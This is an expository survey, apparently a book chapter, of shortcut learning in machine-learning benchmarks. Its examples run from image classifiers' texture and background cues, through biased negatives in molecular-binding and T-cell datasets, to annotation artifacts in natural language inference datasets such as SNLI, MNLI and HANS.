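A test can also present two cues that point to different classes and record which one the model follows. Robert Geirhos and others used this approach in 2019 to argue that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on texture, whereas people rely on shape. In their *cue-conflict test*, an algorithm redraws a picture of one object with the surface patterns of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. The answer "boat" counts as shape and "chair" as texture.

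The networks tended to choose texture, while people tended to choose shape. But the test compares only two cues, and the result may depend on how prominent each is in the altered image. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to how Geirhos and colleagues built the test. First, the "texture" also carries colour and pieces of outline. Second, it covers the background as well as the object, so the network sees much more texture than shape. Third, the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

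Burgert and colleagues instead measured how much accuracy a network loses when one kind of information is weakened. They disrupted shape by dividing the image into a grid and shuffling the squares. A 3 × 3 grid mainly affects the overall outline, which they call global shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts, or local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified images from 16 everyday categories. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of names instead of icons.

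The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
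| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no built-in preference for texture and rely mostly on local shape. They also compared two versions of ResNet50 with the same architecture and found that better training can greatly reduce this reliance. But some other networks, such as EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, kept less than a quarter of their accuracy when local shape was disrupted, despite modern training.

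The table's comparison between shape and texture is somewhat uneven. Burgert and colleagues checked their alterations on 800 images with numerical measures of shape and texture. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left about 18% of the original shape score, but the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture score. A network that relied equally on both would therefore probably lose more accuracy from the shuffling. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations do not remove a feature completely and that shuffling adds artificial edges. They also chose most of the test images from those that a ResNet50 classified most confidently, which may favour whatever features that network uses. Their results cast doubt on the cue-conflict test as a measure of reliance but do not establish how much more networks depend on shape than on texture.

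The shuffling result also limits what one can conclude from BagNets. The squares of a 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than the patches the larger BagNet uses. A classifier that only counted local features should therefore lose little accuracy when the squares are shuffled, except where the cuts split a feature. But the standard ResNet50 lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy. Small patches are enough to classify many ImageNet images, but this network apparently also used information that extends beyond them.

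Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet50 on medical images, where it depended more on colour, and on aerial and satellite images, where it depended more on texture. This fits the idea that the classes determine which features are useful, since fields and residential areas differ more in surface pattern than in outline. But the images changed along with the classes, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

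The type of network also affects how much a model relies on shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) trained several types on data containing the same artificial shortcuts. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, made almost no use of the real features, especially when they had no information about the position of each patch. Convolutional networks trained with a low learning rate relied less heavily on the shortcuts.

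### Removing one shortcut of several

Waterbirds contains one planted shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each image shows a car in the centre, a background behind it and another object to its right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds and objects, such as forest roads and cows, at the same rates. The two cues are independent within each class, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of the images.

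Standard training gave 97.6% accuracy when the groups had the same proportions as in training. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell in the groups where one or both cues pointed to the wrong class.

| Training method | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
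| Group DRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO with both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When both cues were misleading, the network with standard training was right only 28.4% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Group DRO with background labels made the network less dependent on the background but more than doubled the drop in accuracy caused by a misleading object. The reverse happened with object labels. When training gives more weight to cars on unusual backgrounds, relying on the background no longer reliably reduces the error, but the object beside the car still matches the class 95% of the time. Reward models, which score chatbot replies, can similarly swap one bias for another.

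SUBG, which balances the groups by discarding training images, had an even larger side effect. With object labels, it eliminated the loss from a misleading object but increased the loss from a misleading background from 15.3 to 60.2 points. It also left the network with much less data, which may account for part of this increase.

Some methods try to find the shortcut without labels, by observing what a network learns early in training. Li and colleagues found that the shortcut such a method removed depended on when it observed the network. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of cases and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. One such method, EIIL, reduced the accuracy loss from a misleading background to 4.2 points when it used the network from the first pass, but the loss from a misleading object rose to 24.7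 points. With the network from the second pass, the losses were 21.5 points for the background and 6.8 for the object.

Li and colleagues also found an accidental shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs in the "carton" class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. None of the carton images in the validation set has one, so ordinary testing could not show whether networks used the watermark to recognise cartons.

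Li and colleagues put a similar watermark on every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. A ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. CLIP's accuracy on cartons also rose, by 12 to 16 points. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, one of the web collections used to train CLIP models.

Attempts to remove one shortcut sometimes strengthened another on ImageNet too, but the evidence is weaker than on UrbanCars. In these experiments, Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50. The watermark raised the model's accuracy on cartons by 30 points, and by 36 points after training designed to reduce its use of texture. The validation set has only 50 cartons, so the six-point difference amounts to three pictures.

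The same paper proposes *Last Layer Ensemble*, which trains several final layers, each on images altered in a different way, and learns how much weight to give each layer for a new image. On UrbanCars, this method reduced the loss in accuracy to 2.1 points for a misleading background, 2.7 for a misleading object and 5.9 for both. It does not need labels for individual images, but its users must know in advance which kinds of shortcut to alter.

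### Tests built around one model's errors

Researchers often choose hard test images by selecting those that an existing model gets wrong. This can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two classifiers each fail on 20 of the same 100 photographs, and 10 of these failures are shared. On a test made of the first classifier's 20 failures, the first scores 0% and the second scores 50%. A test made of the second classifier's failures reverses these scores, although the two are equally accurate on the full set of 100.

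In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) suspected that a bias of this kind had made CLIP look good. CLIP had done much better than ImageNet-trained models on earlier robustness tests, but those tests were mostly built for ImageNet-trained models. Wang and colleagues therefore built CounterAnimal, a test designed for CLIP.

The CounterAnimal dataset contains about 13,000 animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife. Each photograph is labelled by its background. The dataset includes only the 45 classes in which one particular CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each class, the background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those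 on grass.

Every CLIP model tested was less accurate on the hard group than on the easy group, by 9.4 to 30.2 percentage points. The drop for ImageNet-trained models was 7.7 to 20.3 points. These ranges overlap, but the difference between CLIP and ImageNet-trained models is clearer when they have the same architecture.

| Architecture | Fall for CLIP models | Fall for the ImageNet-trained model |
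|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 19.1 | 13.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 22.2 to 30.2 | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 14.4 to 20.9 | 10.0 |

The model that Wang and colleagues used to select the photographs had the largest fall, 30.2 points. To avoid this bias, they left out models with the same architecture or training data when they studied the effect of size. The comparison with ImageNet-trained models is still not neutral, because other CLIP models probably share some weaknesses with the model used for selection. CounterAnimal shows that CLIP models have systematic weaknesses that earlier tests missed, but it cannot show that they are less robust in general.

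Different kinds of models share some weaknesses. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared how much accuracy each of 89 models lost on each class when the usual spurious cues were missing. These per-class losses had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. A test based on one model's errors can therefore reveal a problem that other models share, even if it exaggerates the problem for the model that made the errors.

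Wang and colleagues also made images of nine classes of objects on coloured backgrounds, with each class paired with a particular colour in 80% of the training images. Fine-tuning CLIP with its usual image-and-caption objective made it no more robust to a change of colours than ordinary supervised training did. Because this comparison did not depend on finding a model's failures, it is better evidence that CLIP's objective gives no special protection, at least against a shortcut this simple.

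Later studies question whether CounterAnimal measures reliance on backgrounds. An animal on an unusual background may also be smaller, partly hidden or in an unusual pose. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested this by replacing the background with grey and cropping the image around the animal. For two of the CLIP models, the gap between the easy and hard groups stayed almost the same, at about 10% and 6% respectively, so the background in the test photographs could not have caused it. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) makes the same criticism and introduces COVAR, a dataset of controlled variations for measuring the effect of the background more directly.

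*From What to How* (2025) used a different test, which measured how well models distinguish real examples of a class from pictures that contain only a spurious cue for it. CLIP did better than linear classifiers, even though some of the pictures came from a search for CLIP's failures. It did much worse when a class name had two meanings, such as "crane", or when the image contained misleading text.

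*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses CounterAnimal's photographs but chooses which classes the classifier must distinguish, pairing animals that look alike, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken. The classifier is trained on images in which each species appears on only one kind of background. The test includes images of each species on the other's background, which a classifier that has learned the background gets wrong. This design makes the shortcut explicit, but the photographs still come from a collection that Wang and colleagues selected using the errors of one CLIP model.

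## Molecular binding: the same positives with different negatives

In most of the photograph studies, either the pictures changed along with the classes or only the test changed. Research on molecular binding comes closer to a natural experiment. Several groups have combined the same positives with different negatives, partly because the field has no standard way of choosing negatives.

The task is to predict whether a molecule binds to a given target, usually a protein. Many drugs work by binding to a protein and changing what it does, so a good model could help chemists choose which of a million molecules to test first. The core feature is the fit between the molecule and the target, which a model can't in general predict from either one alone.

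Databases record many pairs of molecules that bind but few that don't. Vandoren, Van Deuren and colleagues say in *Machine Learning for TCR Repertoire Epitope Annotation and Pattern Discovery* (2026) that it is largely unknown which immune cell receptors do not bind a given target. Developers therefore have to create most of their negative examples, and different methods of creating them leave different cues that models can learn.

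### The decoys in DUD-E

DUD-E is a widely used dataset for testing models that search for drugs. It lists 22,886 *actives*, molecules that bind to one of 102 proteins, and over a million *decoys*, molecules presumed not to bind. Its makers matched the decoys to the actives in physical properties such as weight, so that a model could not use those properties to tell them apart.

DUD-E's makers also wanted to avoid decoys that bind. *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance* (Chen, Cruz and colleagues, 2019) describes the rule they used. For each active, they ranked the candidate decoys by structural similarity to it and discarded the most similar 75%. They measured similarity by comparing *fingerprints*, which record the small structural patterns in each molecule. The score is the number of patterns two molecules share, divided by the number found in at least one of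 them. If one molecule has 40 patterns, another has 50 and they share 30, the score is 30/60, or 0.5.

The rule makes chemical sense, since similar molecules often bind to the same protein. But it also removed the hard negatives, which resemble actives but don't bind, so a model could identify actives by their resemblance to other actives without using any information about the protein.

Chen and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks that received a three-dimensional grid of the atoms in the protein's binding site and in the molecule placed there. They trained a separate network for each protein on 500 decoys and half of the protein's actives, then tested it on 500 new decoys and the remaining actives. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random active above a random decoy. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

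The average AUC was 0.98, and it was still 0.98 when Chen and colleagues replaced the protein with a single dummy atom and trained new networks. Partial-input tests like this one also revealed clues in language datasets. Chen and colleagues then removed the protein only at test time from the inputs to the networks that had trained with it. The AUC changed by an average of 0.0006, so these networks were making almost no use of the protein, much as the encoders trained on synthetic images made little use of shape when colour was enough.

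These results alone do not show that the networks failed to learn about binding. Each network dealt with only one protein, so it could in principle have learned what fits that binding site from the molecules alone, especially as the input included their positions in the site. A further experiment makes this explanation unlikely. Chen and colleagues trained networks on ten proteins together and tested them on the other 92, where predicting what fits should require information about the protein. The average AUC was 0.80 whether or not the input included the protein.

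The actives could have stood out because those for one protein tend to resemble each other, because the selection rule gave all the decoys something in common, or both. The second reason would explain, for example, why eleven networks trained without protein information had an AUC above 0.9 on COMT, an enzyme unrelated to any of the proteins they had trained for. The molecules in the COMT set did not resemble those in their training sets either.

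To separate the two explanations, Chen and colleagues replaced the test decoys with actives for other proteins. They chose these with a docking program, which estimates how well a molecule fits a binding site, taking the actives it rated most likely to bind, up to 50 from each of the other 101 proteins. The table shows the average AUC of the networks trained without the protein being tested. Both columns use the same networks and the same actives for that protein.

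| Protein in the test | DUD-E decoys | Actives for other proteins as decoys |
|---|---|---|
| The one the network trained for | 0.983 | 0.927 |
| One with a similar function | 0.835 | 0.682 |
| One with a different function | 0.618 | 0.500 |

On proteins with a different function, the networks fell to chance, so their earlier success on those proteins had depended on the decoys. The 0.927 in the first row probably reflects the resemblance among actives for the same protein. Recognizing this resemblance can help chemists find close relatives of a known drug, but it is less useful for finding a new type. Chen and colleagues did not train networks on the new decoys, so the table doesn't show whether better decoys would have made the networks use the protein.

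Gnina and Pafnucy, two published networks trained on a different collection of protein structures and binding strengths, had average AUCs of 0.709 and 0.632 on DUD-E. AutoDock Vina, a conventional docking program, had an average of 0.725. Without training on DUD-E's decoys, neither network outperformed Vina.

### Label reversal

A model can also ignore the fit if some molecules bind more often than others in its training data. If a drug is nearly always labelled "binds" there, the model can predict "binds" whenever it sees that drug. *How Advanced Artificial Intelligence Technologies Shape Drug–Drug and Drug–Target Interaction Modeling* (Sun and Wang, 2026) reports that the developers of a model called TransformerCPI found that memorising such frequencies could produce misleadingly high scores. They designed a *label-reversal* test in which each drug and each target appears with both labels.

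| | Target M | Target N |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | binds | does not bind |
| Drug B | does not bind | binds |

A model has to use the combination of drug and target to rank both binding pairs above both non-binding pairs. Knowing only one of them isn't enough, and neither is adding a separate score for each. If a model scores a pair as *p*(drug) + *q*(target), the two binding pairs have a total of *p*(A) + *q*(M) + *p*(B) + *q*(N), and the two non-binding pairs have the same total, so the binding pairs cannot both score above the non-binding pairs.

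Sun and Wang propose another test that is easier to apply to a large dataset. They gave four models pairs in which a drug or protein was matched with itself, expecting scores close to zero. Many pairs scored highly, and the scores correlated with how often the drug or protein had a positive label in training (coefficients between 0.38 and 0.63). This suggests that the models had memorised which molecules bind often. However, some proteins bind to copies of themselves, and a drug in the place of a protein is unlike anything a drug–target model sees in training. The label-reversal test avoids both problems because it uses real drug–target pairs.

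### Two sources of T-cell negatives

T cells are immune cells that use receptors to recognise fragments of proteins, such as those from a virus, on the surface of other cells. These fragments are called *epitopes*. Models that predict which receptors bind which epitopes could help researchers design vaccines and cancer treatments.

Developers usually make negatives in one of two ways. *Swapped negatives* pair an epitope with receptors that bind other epitopes. *Background negatives* pair it with receptors from a general collection, such as those in a healthy person's blood. Swapping resembles label reversal because the same receptor appears as a positive with one epitope and as a negative with others.

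*NetTCR-2.1* (Montemurro, Jessen and Nielsen, 2022) compared swapped negatives with negatives from an outside experiment. It used 2,541 known pairs of receptors and epitopes, covering six epitopes, with about five negatives of each kind for every known pair. The company 10X Genomics had exposed T cells to 50 epitopes, and the outside negatives were the receptors that bound to none of them.

They trained the same type of network with swapped negatives, 10X negatives or both, always using the same positives. The networks trained with swapped negatives did well when tested with swapped negatives, but worse with 10X negatives. Those trained with 10X negatives did well on new 10X negatives, but much worse on swapped ones. The networks trained with both did well in both tests, and only slightly worse in each than the networks trained with just that kind of negative. Training with both kinds also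 gave them about twice as many negatives to learn from, which may partly explain their success. The number of negatives cannot explain why the other networks did worse when the kind of negative changed.

Montemurro and colleagues suggest that receptors in the 10X negatives differ from the known binders as a group. A network could then recognise a binder to influenza by features that binders to many epitopes share. Those features don't help with swapped negatives, whose receptors are also known binders. A network trained only with swapped negatives has the opposite problem, because its training data include no receptors outside this group.

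Montemurro and colleagues also compared their network with a simple program that scores a receptor by its similarity to known binders, and the result depended on the choice of negatives. The two did about equally well with 10X negatives, but the network was clearly better with swapped negatives. Someone who had run only the 10X test might have concluded that the network had learned little beyond similarity.

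It can be hard to tell whether a cue in such data is a shortcut. For one melanoma epitope, 85% of the binding receptors used a particular gene, compared with 5% of the negatives. The likelihood ratio, the measure used for the ducks, is therefore 17. Montemurro and colleagues could not tell whether this difference came from the biology of binding or from how the data were collected.

Two papers from 2026 give conflicting advice about negatives. *Bridging model performance and clinical utility in T cell receptor-epitope binding prediction* (Wang, Lu and Suo, 2026) draws on an evaluation of 50 models. It reports that models trained with background negatives tend to learn differences between datasets, and do much worse when the negatives are receptors that bind other epitopes. The paper favours these swapped negatives as a more direct test of whether a model can identify which epitope a receptor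 recognises.

In *Modeling TCR‐Epitope Recognition Specificity*, Gfeller, Racle and Roessner (2026) advise against using swapped negatives in benchmarks. They accept that background negatives can carry traces of the study they came from, but argue that swapped negatives can too, because receptors for different epitopes often come from different studies. A model can also learn to recognise the negatives. In the NetTCR-2.1 data, for example, 969 of the 2,392 swapped negatives for one epitope from a common herpesvirus were receptors that bind an influenza epitope. A model could therefore reject 41% of the negatives by recognising those receptors, without learning anything about the herpesvirus epitope.

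The two recommendations suit different purposes. Someone searching a patient's blood for receptors that recognise a virus must pick them out from a huge number of others, most of which have unknown targets. Background receptors are better negatives for this task. A test of whether a model has learned what makes a receptor bind one epitope and not another should include receptors that bind other epitopes as negatives. The NetTCR-2.1 results support training with both kinds of negatives and reporting a separate score for each, since a model could fail on one kind and still have a good average.

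Both papers report that sequence-based models fail on epitopes missing from their training data. Gfeller and colleagues add that shared quirks in the training and test negatives can make such models appear to succeed. These failures suggest that the models have learned what receptors for particular epitopes look like, but not a general rule for which receptors bind which epitopes. Some methods that first predict the three-dimensional structure of the receptor and epitope together have done better on a few new epitopes.

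### Antibodies

Antibodies are proteins that the immune system makes to bind foreign molecules, called *antigens*. The dataset for the model *AbAgIntPre* contains 918 known antibody–antigen complexes, sorted into 408 groups by the similarity of their antigens. Its labels rest on the assumption that the antibodies in a group bind all its antigens but none from other groups. This produced 3,892 positive pairs, and the same number of negatives came from randomly pairing antibodies and antigens from different groups. Many of these negatives may be easy, because the antibody and the antigen come from unrelated complexes.

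The HER2 dataset, a benchmark in *MAMMAL* (2024), contains negatives that are much closer to the positives. All its antibodies are variants of the cancer drug trastuzumab, with up to ten changes in one short region. Of these, 8,935 bind to the protein HER2 and 25,114 do not. MAMMAL, a model for several kinds of biological data, reached an AUC of 0.928. A model can't do well here just by recognising a broad type of antibody. But the antigen is always HER2, so the test cannot show whether a model takes it into account.

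These datasets differ in their positives as well as their negatives, so their scores do not isolate the effect of either. Ursu and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) made a more controlled comparison. They simulated binding with known rules, much as other researchers had built images from known features, and varied the definition of the negative class. *The importance of negative training data for robust antibody binding prediction*, a commentary on this work by Ta and Stokes (2025), reports that the choice of negatives affected both the models and their ability to generalise. It adds that sometimes "the best way to get better is to train harder", which suggests that models benefit from negatives that are hard to distinguish from binders.

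### Fifteen sets of negatives for microRNA

The broadest comparison with fixed positives concerns microRNAs, short molecules that reduce a gene's activity by binding to the messenger RNA that carries its instructions. *Benchmarking the negatives* (Cohen-Davidi and Veksler-Lublinsky, 2024) took 3,517 interactions that an experiment had detected in human liver-cancer cells and built 15 sets of negatives for them. Some sets shuffled the letters of a real RNA sequence, others paired real microRNAs with sites where the experiment had not found them binding, and three came from a database of experiments that had found no interaction.

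The classifiers used 500 features of each pair, such as predicted binding strength, and trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Most were 74% to 85% accurate on new examples from their own set, but a few were much more accurate for suspicious reasons.

Classifiers reached about 93% accuracy when the negatives contained messenger RNA with its letters shuffled one at a time. This shuffling preserves the number of each letter but changes how often particular letters occur next to each other. The classifiers relied heavily on these pair frequencies to distinguish real sequences from shuffled ones. When the shuffling preserved the pair frequencies, accuracy fell to between 74% and 80%.

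The highest accuracy, 95%, came from a set of experimentally measured negatives from liver tissue. In this set, 5% of the microRNAs accounted for 90% of the interactions, compared with 33% among the positives. The classifier could apparently do well by learning the characteristics of a few microRNAs. Measured negatives therefore do not guarantee a dataset free of shortcuts.

Cohen-Davidi and Veksler-Lublinsky left out the sets with these obvious biases and tested each remaining classifier on the negatives from the other sets. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 82%. One classifier trained on measured negatives was 78% accurate when the test negatives contained shuffled microRNAs, but only 55% accurate when the test negatives combined real microRNAs and messenger RNAs that had not been found together. Both tests used the same positives, and the classifier missed about 20% of them each time. But it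 wrongly accepted 24% of the negatives in the first test and 70% in the second.

One cause of such differences was how much of the messenger RNA the researchers searched for a possible binding site. A longer stretch offers more places to bind, so its best site tends to have a stronger predicted bond. Binding strength should help identify real interactions, but its usefulness to a classifier depended on how the researchers chose the negative sites.

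Cohen-Davidi and Veksler-Lublinsky also trained a classifier on a balanced mixture of all their kinds of negatives. Mixed training had worked in NetTCR-2.1, but this classifier could not identify the negatives correctly. They explain that each method of generating negatives had left its own bias, so the classifier found no consistent pattern that separated all the negatives from the positives. Mixing may have made the individual shortcuts less useful, and the 500 features may have contained too little information about real binding to replace them. If so, mixing was not necessarily a mistake. NetTCR-2.1 also combined only two kinds of negatives and used a different type of model, so the two results do not show how many kinds one can safely mix.

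Training without negatives did not work either. Two methods that learn only from positives classified nearly all the negatives as real interactions, and their accuracy was about 50%. One of them was Isolation Forest. Its close counterpart Random Forest, which learns from both classes, reached 78% with measured negatives.

### Negatives that really bind

Making negatives more similar to the positives removes easy cues, but it also raises the risk that some of the supposed non-binders really bind. These mislabelled items, or *false negatives*, make a good model look worse than it is. Suppose that a fraction *h* of the negatives in a test are binders. A model that recognises binding perfectly but can't distinguish these from the labelled positives will rank a positive above one of them only half the time. Its AUC will be

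(1 − *h*) + *h*/2 = 1 − *h*/2

If 20% of the negatives really bind, even this model will score only 0.90. A model that has learned to detect the decoys could score higher. In training, these mislabelled negatives also penalise a model for correctly recognising a fit.

The risk that a supposed negative actually binds depends on the kind of molecule. It was a reasonable concern for DUD-E, since a molecule that closely resembles a known drug may well bind to the same protein. For T cells, Gfeller and colleagues consider the risk small because only a tiny fraction of receptors bind to any given epitope. Vandoren and colleagues are more cautious, noting that background collections may contain receptors that bind to epitopes many people's T cells recognise, and that a receptor in a swapped pair may bind both epitopes, particularly if they are similar. Wang, Lu and Suo, by contrast, list a lower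 risk of false negatives as an advantage of swapping. Settling the question would require laboratory tests of the supposed negatives.

Researchers can reduce the problem by taking positives and negatives from the same experiment. *Hermes* (2026) does this for drug-like molecules with data from DNA-encoded libraries, large collections in which each molecule carries a DNA tag. Researchers expose a library to a protein and read the tags to find which molecules have become more common among those that stick to it. In the *Hermes* training set, these molecules are the positives, and the negatives come from the rest of the library. This avoids differences between separate sources of molecules, although a weak signal does not prove that a molecule cannot bind.

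Gfeller and colleagues propose a similar approach for T cells. Researchers would label an epitope to see which cells in a blood sample bind to it, then sequence the receptors of the cells that bind and those that don't. Since all the receptors would come from the same donor and go through the same laboratory process, a model would have much less opportunity to use differences between donors or studies as a shortcut.

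## Natural language inference: how annotators' contrasts left clues

Many of the negatives in the molecular datasets came from recombining or shuffling existing items. For the two main natural language inference (NLI) datasets, paid annotators wrote the alternatives instead, and people write false sentences differently from true ones.

In NLI, a model reads two sentences, the *premise* and the *hypothesis*, and chooses one of three labels. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if it could be either. Suppose the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true. The core feature is the relation between the two sentences, so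 a model should need both.

### Three sentences for every caption

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced SNLI, which has about 570,000 pairs of sentences according to *Lost in Inference* (2024). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw the caption of a photograph and wrote three more captions. One had to be definitely true of the photo, one possibly true and one definitely false. The instructions illustrated this with sentences about dogs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) describes MNLI, whose makers used largely the same method with premises from many kinds of written and spoken English.

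Each worker wrote one hypothesis per label for the same premise, so a model can learn almost nothing about the label from the premise alone. The topic and the writer's general style don't give away the label either, because the same person wrote all three hypotheses about the same scene. However, the way the writer made each hypothesis true, possible or false can still reveal its label.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for such habits by finding the words most strongly associated with each label. Three of these habits appear in the SNLI hypotheses for the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

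| Label | Hypothesis | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Make the wording vaguer |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Add a purpose |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Add a negation |

Workers often made a true sentence by replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". To contradict a premise, they used words such as "nobody" and "no", or said the person was sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. "Cat" also signaled contradiction, probably because many photographs showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their example of an entailment contains "animals" and "outdoors" and their neutral example adds a purpose.

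Hypothesis length was another clue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had 9 words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailments had 7 or fewer. Some workers apparently wrote entailments by deleting words from the premise. Every word of the hypothesis was also in the premise in 8.8% of entailments, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. If the three labels were equally common, a hypothesis made only of the premise's words would be an entailment about 96% of the time.

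### Guessing the label without the premise

Two groups tested how well these clues predict the label by training classifiers that were given only the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues used a simple program that counts words and pairs of adjacent words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues used a neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). The table compares the accuracy of these classifiers with that of the *majority baseline* (always choosing the most common label) and DIIN, a strong model of the time that used both sentences. The MNLI figures are for the same genres as the training data.

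| | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 34% | 35% |
| Hypothesis only, Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Hypothesis only, Poliak and colleagues | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| DIIN, both sentences | 86.5% | 77.0% |

Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on SNLI, MNLI and eight other datasets. It beat the majority baseline by 35 percentage points on SNLI and 20 on MNLI, where people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. On four of the other eight, it did no better than the baseline. But they saw no general pattern by construction method, and the datasets also differ in size, subject and number of labels.

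A high score from a hypothesis-only model needs interpretation. On SPR, one of the automatically generated datasets, the model beat the baseline by 21 points, partly by distinguishing likely statements such as "Experts were sentient" from unlikely ones such as "The campaign was sentient". This distinction reflects real knowledge about the world, although it still lets a model ignore the premise. In FN+, another of these datasets, automatic word replacement had produced many ungrammatical hypotheses, which were usually not entailed. This cue is a clearer case of a shortcut because grammar has no logical bearing on entailment.

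These scores show that the cues exist. To find out whether models given both sentences use them, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. One such model, DIIN, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on its hard ones. The researchers concluded that these models rely heavily on the cues.

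The gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. The hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on them by definition, so a model that scores 72.7% must work differently, most likely by using the premise. Later experiments that edited the premise, described in the first section, also showed that models trained on both sentences often use the premise.

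Removing the easy examples from the training data would not necessarily help either. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead, though this also has limits.

Another option is to change what workers are asked to write. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), workers tried, over three rounds, to write hypotheses that a trained model would misjudge. A hypothesis-only model trained on the resulting data was 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5% accurate in the three rounds, so the hypothesis alone revealed much less about the label than in SNLI. But in the last two rounds, the same type of model trained with both sentences scored only about 43%. A hypothesis-only score close to the full model's can mean that the cues are strong or, as here, that the full model does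 poorly on the task.

### HANS and the overlap rules

Hypothesis-only tests can't detect a cue that depends on both sentences, such as how many words they share. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI follow three rules based on such cues, each of which predicts entailment. They built a challenge set called HANS in which each rule gives the wrong answer half the time.

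- The *lexical overlap* rule applies if all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. It wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".
- The *subsequence* rule applies if the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. It wrongly predicts that "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced".
- The *constituent* rule applies if the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. It wrongly predicts that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept".

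Training on MNLI does little to stop a model from learning these rules. McCoy and colleagues counted the training examples that support each rule and those that contradict it. The rules are nested, so the counts in the first row include those in the second, which include those in the third.

| Rule | Supporting examples | Contradicting examples | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
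| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The counterexamples are probably rare because of how people write contradictions and neutral sentences. A worker who needs a false sentence can add "not" or describe a different activity, which is easier than rearranging the premise's words. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that any NLI dataset written this way would also have few counterexamples. Even the 261 that exist may do little to help a model learn about word order. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle these with a separate rule about negation.

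Only about 0.6% of MNLI's 392,702 training examples fall under any of the rules, so following the rules barely changes a model's score on MNLI's own test. But a model could learn a looser version of the overlap rule from the many pairs that share most but not all of their words.

HANS contains 30,000 pairs that McCoy and colleagues generated from 30 sentence templates, with equal numbers of entailments and non-entailments for each rule. They kept the sentences plausible and used only verbs common enough in MNLI. Non-entailment covers both contradiction and neutral, which leaves two labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

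They trained four models on MNLI. The strongest was BERT, a language model first trained on a large amount of unlabelled text. It was 84% accurate on MNLI's test set and at least 95% accurate on the HANS entailments, where the rules give the right answer. The next table shows each model's accuracy on the non-entailments, where the rules give the wrong answer.

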